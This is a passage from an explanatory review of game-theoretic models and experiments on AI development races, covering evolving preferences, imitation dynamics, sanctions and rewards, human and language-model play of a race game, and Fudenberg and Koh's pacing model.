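Even a small chance of seeing rivals' preferences can make universal racing unstable. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable for any positive probability of seeing preferences. Mutual cooperation doesn't necessarily become stable as a result, because a population of players who prefer to match their rival's action is vulnerable to anyone who can fool them.

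The rival also has to respond to the preferences it observes. The paper on complexity costs adds players who commit to a fixed action and ignore their rival's preferences. Suppose k is 0.5, m is 12 and everyone else always chooses 8, which is what two selfish players would choose. An altruist with a weight of 1/3 chooses 8.67 against them and gets 63.6. Because they don't respond to its altruism, it would have done better to choose 8 and get 64. Once such commitments are possible, altruism is no longer the only stable result.

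The paper addresses this by including the effort of thinking in the model. In a single game, a fixed action takes less effort than working out a best reply to each rival, and even a tiny amount of extra effort favours the selfish fixed action. A player facing many different games would need many fixed actions, so one general preference may then take less effort. In the paper's simulations with two games, other-regarding preferences became stable again when each separately tuned action required enough effort. The paper admits that the effort required looked unrealistically large compared with that of rational choice, but argues that it may be plausible in some settings.

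In repeated games, a player that cares about both players' payoffs can also lead a selfish rival to cooperate. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates players who adjust their strategies by trial and error. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. The alternative learner tries to raise the total when the two payoffs are close and to narrow the gap when they aren't. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where helping costs 1 and gives the other player 2, only about 6% of runs with two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. When one of the two was an alternative learner, most runs did. The alternative learner came to cooperate conditionally, in a way that made cooperation profitable for its selfish opponent, and the opponent didn't need to know its goal.

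McAvoy and colleagues then let learning rules spread according to their success. Selfish learning did well if players changed their learning rules about as often as their strategies, but other rules routinely displaced it if learning rules changed more slowly. Slower change may be the more natural assumption for a company, which can change its release schedule every month but seldom changes its purpose. However, the learners in the model know how a small change in strategy would affect their payoffs, which would be hard for a company to know when its rival is secretive.

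### When players can lie about what they want

If matchers cooperate with anyone they believe to be a matcher, a racer has reason to pose as one. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. Players can give up some of their payoff to become more cunning, and a more cunning player has some chance of deceiving a less cunning one. If it succeeds, it sees the other player's exact preferences and can make that player believe anything about what it will do. If it fails, both players see each other's preferences.

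Heller and Mohlin prove that, under mild conditions, the efficient outcome is stable if and only if the most a player can gain by deviating while its rival cooperates is no greater than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the cost of extra cunning divided by its probability of success against a player with none, minimized over levels of cunning.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing against a pacing rival gains 2. Suppose cunning costs 0.5. If it works 20% of the time, the effective cost is 2.5 and cooperation is stable, because a deceiver averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.9, less than the 3 that honest players get. If it works 40% of the time, the effective cost is 1.25 and the deceiver averages 3.3, so cooperation is unstable. Racing isn't stable either, because in their model no inefficient outcome is stable in a game like this. The mix of preferences therefore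 never settles.

In a stag hunt, a player gains nothing by racing against a rival that paces, so mutual pacing is stable even if deception takes almost no effort. This is another reason it matters which of the two games AI developers are in. The model makes cooperation harder to sustain by giving deceivers so much control over their victims, but easier by assuming that everyone who isn't deceived sees everything. Heller and Mohlin stress that their results depend heavily on the second assumption.

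### When players can choose their partners

Cooperative players can also survive if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. In a version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, nobody can see preferences, but each player meets its own kind with probability r and a random player otherwise. A few players who always pace, in a population of racers, average 3r, while the racers average about 1. The pacers therefore spread if r is above one third. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found a more general result in 2013. In their model, some players care partly about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. These players succeed when the weight they give this concern equals the degree to which players meet their own kind.

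Wang and Wu don't fix r. Their players choose partners, and any two who would both do better together can leave their current partners. Selfish players can fail because they may be unable to cooperate even with each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who care only about the pair's total payoff can fail because they accept a low payoff for themselves if it raises the total. Suppose two developers get 3 each if both pace and nothing if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. A developer that cares only about the total will accept the 1, since 7 + 1 is more than 3 + 3, and a selfish partner will take the 7 every time.

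Two kinds of player avoid both problems. The first cares first about the total payoff and second about its own share. If it keeps getting 1, it can leave and find another like itself, and the two can toss a coin to decide who races, which gives them 4 each on average. The second kind, which Wang and Wu call parochial efficient, gets satisfaction only from dealing with its own kind, and maximises the total when it does so. When preferences are hidden, the first kind can do badly because a prospective partner may be an impostor. The parochial kind still does at least as well as any competitor, because it moves only to meet its own kind, and an impostor's behaviour can't make that move less worthwhile.

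Companies can choose whom to share safety research with or merge with, so partner choice could matter among them. The idea is harder to apply to the United States and China, because neither can pick another superpower to race against. The type that does best has no concern for outsiders, which might help a group of allied developers cooperate but wouldn't help them reach a deal with a rival group.

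### Why a handful of developers is different

Preferences don't evolve in the well-known models of AI races. Armstrong and colleagues hold enmity fixed, and Han and colleagues let strategies spread through a population of developers without changing what the developers want, so applying the results above to AI developers is an analogy. The paper on complexity costs mentions AI only in a remark about software rather than companies. It suggests that AI agents that learn from rewards and train together might develop altruism or spite, to the extent that their training tasks fit the paper's assumptions.

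An obvious weakness of the analogy is that these models usually assume an infinite population, while there are only a few leading AI developers. Heller and Mohlin note that spiteful behaviour can evolve in finite populations, and Bester and Güth's game shows why. When k is 0.5, an altruist facing a selfish rival gets 64.3, slightly more than the 64 it would get by being selfish, but its rival gets 66.9. If these are the only two developers and newcomers copy whoever did better, they will copy the selfish one. In a larger group, most selfish players meet only each other and get 64. If everyone meets everyone else equally often, a single altruist with a weight of 1/3 does better than the average selfish player only if there are at least 13 players in total, or at least 6 if its altruism is very slight.

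Games with more than two players create another difficulty. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-Player Games* (Tu and Juang, 2018) studies what happens when several new preferences appear at once. Suppose three developers who all pause get 4 each, and one who breaks the pause alone gets 3. If two break it together, one gets 7 and the other gets 2. No developer gains by breaking the pause alone, and no two can both gain by breaking it together, but the pair's total rises from 8 to 9. Tu and Juang prove that an outcome is safe against any number of new preferences if every group that deviates lowers its own total, a condition this pause does not meet. They also construct a three-player example in which the outcome with the highest total payoff is unstable for a similar reason.

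### Choosing a leader who wants something else

Preferences can also change because someone chooses them. Shareholders appointing a chief executive, or voters electing a government, may do best by choosing someone who doesn't share their aims. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Suppose each player in Bester and Güth's game is an owner who wants only material payoff but has to hire a manager to choose x. An owner who picks the manager's weight, knowing that the rival's manager will respond to it, faces the same trade-off as before. The equilibrium weights are therefore 1/3 when k is 0.5 and −0.2 when k is −0.5. This result holds even with only two owners, because each compares what it would earn with different managers and doesn't care whether the rival earns more.

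In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed firms whose owners can reward managers for sales as well as profits. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner wants a manager who will produce more than a profit-maximising manager would, because rivals will then cut back. Since every owner does this, they all earn less. If firms compete by setting prices, owners prefer managers who will keep prices up, and they all earn more.

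For an AI race, the kind of leader that voters should want depends on the game:

- In chicken, a country that visibly appoints a leader who will always race can expect its rival to give way. If both countries do it, they both get their worst outcome. A leader who sincerely believes that AI is harmless would serve the same purpose.
- In the stag hunt, a country can appoint a leader who will always pace. The rival then does best by pacing too, so one country's appointment is enough to end a race that mistrust would otherwise have caused.
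- In the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who always paces would get 0 against a selfish rival. A leader who paces only when the rival's leader will do the same risks nothing if each country can see what the other's leader wants, and two such leaders can get 3 each.

Delegation works only if the rival can see the appointment and believes that it will last. In the stag hunt, voters would have no reason to replace a careful leader once the rival slowed down, because both sides slowing down is already their best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would do better by switching to a leader who would race, so a rival that expected this would largely ignore the current leader's preferences. A company board that could quietly overrule its chief executive would have the same problem.

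## How safe and unsafe conduct spreads, in models and in experiments

Conduct can spread by imitation even if nobody's preferences change. A developer that sees a careless rival prosper may become careless too, without calculating an equilibrium. Han and colleagues modeled this for AI races, and researchers have since tested a version of the model with people and with language models.

### Copying whoever does well

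In the model, two developers race towards supremacy in some area of AI, which takes W steps. In each round, each developer chooses to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer pays a cost c and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two also share a benefit b from the products they sell along the way, in proportion to their speeds. A developer's payoffs from one round are therefore:

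| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Developer is unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

If b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5, then T is 2.4, R is 1, P is 2 and S is 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, in which two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones.

The first developer to finish the race wins a prize B, and developers that tie split it. A developer that is unsafe throughout the race has a probability q of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned.

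Each developer follows one of the three strategies described at the start: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (copying the rival after a safe first round). Now and then a developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much better the other is doing and β is how strongly success attracts imitators. At β = 0, imitation is a coin toss. At β = 0.1, a developer copies a rival who is 10 ahead 73% of the time. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume that this is rare, so nearly everyone has the same strategy most of the time, and they work out how often each strategy prevails.

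### When the prize is close

If the prize is large and close, the payoffs from individual rounds hardly matter. Han and colleagues average payoffs over the length of the race, so finishing sooner makes the prize worth more per round. If payoffs are scaled so that two safe developers get 1 each, two unsafe developers get s(1 − q) each. When an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe one gets 2s(1 − q) and the safe one gets about 0.

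Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if q is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safety only if safe developers do better than unsafe ones in a population split evenly between them. This condition, called risk dominance, requires R + S > T + P, which holds if q is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the thresholds are the 0.33 and 0.78 given earlier.

| Setback probability | T | R | P | S | Game | Imitation favours |
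|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe |

Han and colleagues call everything between the two thresholds the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there, but the zone contains two different games. Up to q = 2/3 it is a prisoner's dilemma, and a regulator would have to keep enforcing safety indefinitely. Between 2/3 and 0.78 it is a stag hunt in which imitation leads developers to act unsafely. There a regulator might need to act only until most developers were safe, because each developer would then do better by being safe.

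Copying the rival's last move doesn't change the thresholds here, although it protects cooperation in many repeated games. An unsafe rival gets half a step ahead in the first round, the conditionally safe developer never catches up, and the first to finish takes the prize.

The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. With N developers, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(sN·H), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. When s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 for two developers to 0.94 for five.

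### When the prize is distant

If supremacy is a very long way off, developers' payoffs depend mainly on what they earn each round. With the same numbers, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − q) each, so they do better by being safe only if q is above 0.5. But conditionally safe developers displace unsafe ones whenever q is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation therefore leads developers to act safely even though they would earn more if they were all unsafe, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

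That result depends on an odd feature of the payoffs. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe rival acts unsafely in every round but the first, yet it bears no risk of a setback. This would make sense if only the winner could suffer one. When Han and colleagues let a setback wipe out both developers' earnings, the threshold for conditional safety rises to 0.5 and the gap disappears.

In the model, monitoring can also cause excessive caution. If an unsafe developer gets caught half the time and earns nothing in those rounds, always-safe developers displace unsafe ones even when q is zero. Yet two unsafe developers would still earn more than two safe ones whenever q is below one third.

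In both cases, "too careful" means only that the developers earn less than they could. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes losses to anyone else. Their argument for encouraging risk-taking would therefore not apply to a technology that could badly hurt people outside the race.

### Sanctions and rewards

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe developers change their rivals' speed. A sanctioner slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Sanctioning takes effort, so the sanctioner slows down too.

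Suppose a sanction costs both sides the same amount of speed, x, and the prize is large and close. If x is at least s, neither developer can finish. Sanctioners then displace unsafe developers whenever q is above 1 − 1/s, which eliminates the dilemma zone. With a weaker sanction the unsafe developer still wins, but more slowly, and in a long race the threshold works out at about

1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

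At s = 1.5, this falls from 0.78 without a sanction to 0.71 when x is 0.5 and 0.60 when x is 1, so a mild sanction leaves most of the dilemma zone intact.

Sanctions can backfire if they are too effective for what they cost. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Suppose a sanctioner can stop an unsafe rival completely while keeping a speed of 0.5 itself. It then wins the prize alone, and the condition for sanctioners to take over becomes

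1 + 2 × 0.5 > s(1 − q).

At s = 1.5 this is true for every q. If q is only 0.1, sanctioners still take over, and each developer gets 1 where it would have got 1.35 if all of them had been unsafe. Two things have to be true for this to happen: the setback risk must be below 1 − 1/s, and the sanction must hurt its target much more than it hurts the sanctioner. A sanction that costs both sides equally never has this effect when the prize is large. (The standard is again the developers' own earnings.)

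A rewarder instead speeds up a rival that was safe, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff, and loses a little speed itself. Han and colleagues find that rewards can make development faster as well as safer, and that they don't lead to over-regulation. This follows from the payoffs. Two rewarders that each gain g in speed overall get 1 + g each, and rewarders displace unsafe developers if 1 + g > 3s(1 − q). Two unsafe developers get only s(1 − q) each, so rewarders can take over only where they are better off than the developers they replace.

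Rewards depend on developers being willing to give them. A safe developer that accepts help but gives none will be faster than the one that helped it, and will beat it to the prize. If others copy this behavior, the help disappears and unsafe developers can return. A government could avoid this by funding the rewards itself.

### Unequal positions

In the models described so far, any developer is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks, where each competes only with the developers it is linked to. On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results were almost the same as without a network. Scale-free networks, in which a few developers have many links and most have few, reduced unsafe conduct for almost all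 combinations of risk, speed and monitoring. The reduction was larger when a developer's neighbours were often linked to each other.

The difference therefore comes from inequality between players rather than the number of rivals each one has. In research on cooperation in networks, the usual explanation is that many players imitate a successful hub. A safe hub does well because its neighbours become safe too, whereas an unsafe hub makes its neighbours unsafe and so becomes less successful itself. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a small minority of firms.

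This may be good advice for the thousands of companies that build products with AI. It is less relevant to the leading developers, because there are only a few and each competes with all the others. That is the fully connected case, where the dilemma zone is unchanged.

### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of the model on people. Of the 471 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 finished. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 for about 20 minutes.

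To measure their appetite for risk, participants first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Each then played a company racing against another participant's. The payoffs per round were the 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 of the example above, and an unsafe move advanced the company 1.5 steps instead of 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 0.2 chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser kept its smaller earnings however many unsafe moves it had made.

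The table below shows the expected payoffs, in units, if each player had to be either safe or unsafe throughout. The last column shows how often participants were actually unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum setback risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |

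Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is surprising because the incentives are very different. In the simplified game, a player at 60% should be safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to be safe, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough.

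Players in the experiment could switch between safe and unsafe moves, which complicates the comparison. Against a rival who is always safe, a player does better to make one unsafe move and then play safe, since that wins by half a step and carries only a small risk. Always being safe is therefore never an equilibrium when conditional strategies are available. But Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, among the four strategies they consider, starting safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at 90%, because coming second avoids the setback risk altogether. Theory still predicts a large drop in unsafe play between 60% and 90%.

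The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results. Participants in it acted unsafely more often than those in the other two treatments, by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The three treatments also ran at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% treatment but 23% in the 60% treatment, so some of the difference may not be due to risk.

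### Whether falling behind made people unsafe

After their registered hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han did an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which gave the paper its title. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. In the simpler regressions, a rival's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in response, enough to raise a 45% chance to about 66%.

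The evidence about position is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect is significant at the 5% level in only one of the four regressions that include position, and only barely. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect changes sign. In the two regressions that assume position always has the same effect, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe, though not significantly so. This could be because unsafe moves put players ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of leading from the habits of people who lead. The experiment therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that people who have been careful may become less careful as they fall behind.

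Even the effect of the rival's last move is uncertain. Some pairs may have been more careless than others, in which case one player's choices would predict the other's even if neither was responding to the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs, the estimated effect fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

They also fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies: the earlier three and one that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. With strong imitation, the model predicts almost universal unsafe conduct up to a maximum risk of about 60% and almost none above that, which is very different from what people did. It fits the data best with weak imitation (β = 0.01), where a player copies a rival who is 50 units ahead only 62% of the time. The model can therefore reproduce the results only if success has little influence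 on whom people copy.

### What this means for risk preferences

In this experiment, choosing a bolder gamble did not predict unsafe play, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no visible effect. Neither result fits a model that explains unsafe conduct by giving each player a fixed appetite for risk. Under such a model, people who choose bolder gambles should be unsafe more often, and everyone should be safer when the danger is greater.

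Risk preferences may still matter among AI developers. The experiment measured them crudely, with one choice among six small gambles, and losing a few pounds is very different from losing a company. The variables that did predict behaviour also left most of it unexplained. But the result is evidence against assuming that replacing bold leaders with cautious ones would be enough to stop a race, since a cautious person may still match a careless rival.

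The experiment cannot show why people matched their rivals. Someone may match a careless rival because they expect more carelessness, which is a belief, or because they resent being taken advantage of, which is a preference. The experiment also tests only a private danger. Reckless players could lose their own winnings but could not hurt their rivals, whereas most of the models in the earlier sections are about a disaster that everyone shares.

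### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. The table shows how often each model was unsafe in the first five rounds and which feature of the game best predicted its unsafe choices.

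| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum setback risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap between the players |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum setback risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum setback risk |

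(For Claude Opus 5, the statistical method gave the most weight to the rival's last move, but Pham and colleagues point out that both copies were simply following the risk level.)

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but in a different pattern. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at high risk. Under the payoffs in the earlier table, those choices give the better outcome for two players who act alike. Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe choices fell from 100% at 10% risk to 54% at 90% risk, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at all risk levels.

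People varied far more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into 11 groups of similar play. People appeared in every group, while all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two. A simulation of an AI race that used only copies of one model would therefore miss most of the variety in human behaviour, even if its average were right.

The researchers also told some models what kind of executive they were playing. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). This difference is partly to be expected, because people's appetite for risk was a trait measured before the game, while the description given to a model was close to an instruction on how to play.

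With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither pattern supports the prediction that races become steadily less safe as competitors are added, but adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt. When GPT-5-nano had no assigned personality, it was unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%), as the human study's title would suggest. With bold personalities, it was unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because unsafe players had moved into the lead.

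It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues' main test of comprehension used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", the story around the game changed the model's choices if P meant safe but not if Q did. The seven models may have understood much more, but their choices alone can't show that. The results describe how particular models responded to particular prompts and are weak evidence about what a company or a government would do.

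### Strategy exercises

In Intelligence Rising, a strategy exercise about the future of AI, teams play governments and AI companies and can negotiate, unlike the players described above, who could not talk to each other or make deals. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. International agreements recurred in the games, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

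These exercises include much that the models and the online experiment leave out, such as diplomacy, conflicts between companies and their own governments, and unplanned events. But they had no comparison group, and the findings are the facilitators' judgements about games they had helped to run. The designers also decided how dangerous AI would be and what an agreement could achieve, so a game that ends in catastrophe after a race partly reflects their assumptions. The participants had no real company or country at stake, which may have made them more willing to agree to slow down, or more willing to gamble.

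## Slowing down together without a binding agreement

An international agreement like those in Intelligence Rising can hold without anyone to enforce it if each side can see a breach and respond, because breaking the agreement may then leave a side worse off than keeping it.

### How repetition can sustain restraint

Suppose two developers repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with no fixed end. Each values a payoff one round away at δ times the same payoff now. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, pacing until the other races and then racing forever.

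A developer that always paces gets 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks away gets 5 once and then 1 per round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is one half with these numbers. The threat to race forever is credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that is racing.

The folk theorem generalises this result. If players are patient enough and the game has no known last round, they can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects. If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody has a reason to slow down in the last round, so a threat about that round can't deter racing in the one before, and so on back to the start. Even without a known last round, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because it is also an equilibrium for both developers to race in every round.

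Whether the threat deters cheating depends on how soon the rival notices. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, pacing can be sustained only if the rival notices within six rounds.

Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI doesn't fit the standard repeated game, because the game ends once AGI arrives. In the earlier example, a country gains 2.4 by accelerating alone, and both countries lose 1 if either accelerates, which is a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. Suppose instead that AGI arrives in each round with probability z, that if either country accelerates, both do from the next round on, and that ordinary AI earns the same at either pace. A country that accelerates first gains the 2.4 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it loses the 1 either way. It should therefore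 stay careful if 2.4z is less than 1, which means z is below about 42%.

So a one-time prize doesn't rule out cooperation, as long as the prize is unlikely to arrive before the rival can react. But every round of this game is the same. In a real race, a developer that speeds up keeps the lead it gained even after its rival notices, and the danger may grow as capabilities move further ahead of safety.

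### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model an AI race in which preferences change and rivals can cooperate. They ask whether firms that care only about profit could slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Unlike in the same economists' *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped can start again. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Pacing means developing at speed g.

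The danger depends only on the more capable firm. While its capability is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above the threshold, a disaster may arrive at any moment, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2 and β = 1, an extra 0.1 of capability raises a firm's own profits by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

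The first equilibria to consider are those in which a firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and the threshold are now, not on who broke an understanding in the past. There are two strategies to compare. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two level firms keep to the threshold once they reach it, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead chooses the best time to wait for its rival.

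Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may be rising. The last column of the table is for α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium strategies | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
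| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

### Why a lone slowdown fails

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. If it were constant, two racing firms would have a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

When both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 with no risk. When both race, their profits grow at α − β = 1, but the hazard of 0.9 reduces the effective growth rate to 0.1. At a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each firm, and racing together is worth 1/(3 − 0.1) ≈ 0.345. Both firms therefore prefer pacing together to racing together, as they would whenever the hazard exceeded (1 − g)(α − β).

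Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead, its capability is exactly at the threshold, and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader paces, there is no danger for the moment, but its profits grow at only gα − β, which is 0 here. If it races, they grow at 0.1 after allowing for the hazard, so racing is also an equilibrium. The leader would prefer slowing down alone only if the hazard were above (1 − g)α, which is 1.

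The leader also can't stay safe for long by slowing down alone. Once its rival passes it, the rival's capability determines the danger, and the slower firm bears the same risk with lower profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, the leader starts at 0.20 and its rival at 0.10. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. By their formula, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 if the rival stopped racing when it caught up. So the leader's choice depends on whether it expects the rival to keep racing after catching up.

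This resembles the stag hunt. Below 0.5 the game is more like deadlock, because both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together. The prisoner's dilemma no longer arises at any hazard. Whenever both firms prefer pacing together, they can sustain it, because each sees the other's speed at once and neither can get ahead by cheating.

Firms may prefer to race even when everyone else has reason to fear it, because in the model a disaster matters to them only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also considered the harm to society.

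### Getting to the pacing equilibrium

If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, firms may not pace even when they expect each other to. They would have to pause until safety caught up, while still exposed to the danger from the systems they had already built. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two equally advanced firms following the pacing strategy will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise, they race forever. Firms can therefore reach an understanding much more easily before they have built up a large excess of capability.

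Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because a firm gives up less growth by pacing. If the hazard is constant at 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, racing is the only equilibrium when g is below 0.1, and pacing is the only one when g is above 0.55. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above safety, even a g close to 1 doesn't always rule out racing, because racing firms then pull ahead of safety so slowly that the hazard takes a long time to build up.

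The model treats g as fixed. If safety research depends on more advanced systems, a slower race would also lower g and make pacing less attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms respond to past behaviour. A grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing, but when profits have the form above and the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, it works only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This is the same condition as before, so the threat of punishment doesn't extend the range in which firms can pace. It can, however, support more profitable cooperation. If r plus the hazard is less than α, the firms can take turns racing, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Taking turns puts them above the safety threshold, so this cooperation makes things more dangerous for everyone else.

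### When more rivalry makes restraint easier

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, β is larger when a firm loses more from its rival's advance, for instance because their products are close substitutes. When the hazard is constant, a larger β lowers the level at which pacing becomes an equilibrium, (1 − g)(α − β), but does not change the level at which racing stops being one, (1 − g)α. In the example, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.75 if β is 0.5, at 0.5 if β is 1 and at 0.25 if β is 1.5.

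Enmity has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, where making a rival's success more painful never makes the race safer. A team there can take success away from its rival by cutting safety, and the rival can't respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival responds by speeding up too, so a firm can hold it back only if both slow down. A larger β makes that mutual slowdown more valuable.

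β doesn't affect the upper cutoff because that cutoff describes a firm whose rival races regardless. The firm suffers from the rival's progress whether it races or not. So a larger β can make pacing possible, but the firms may still race if they don't expect each other to pace.

The result is less simple if the hazard rises with distance. A larger β then lowers the effective hazard somewhat, because the firms' profits in the later, more dangerous part of a race count for less.

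### When firms can hide what they have built

A rival can respond immediately only if it can see what its competitor is doing. AI firms' internal models are often ahead of the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a monitoring lag, L. A new model becomes visible after L units of time, when its developer releases it. It brings in no profit and adds no danger before then.

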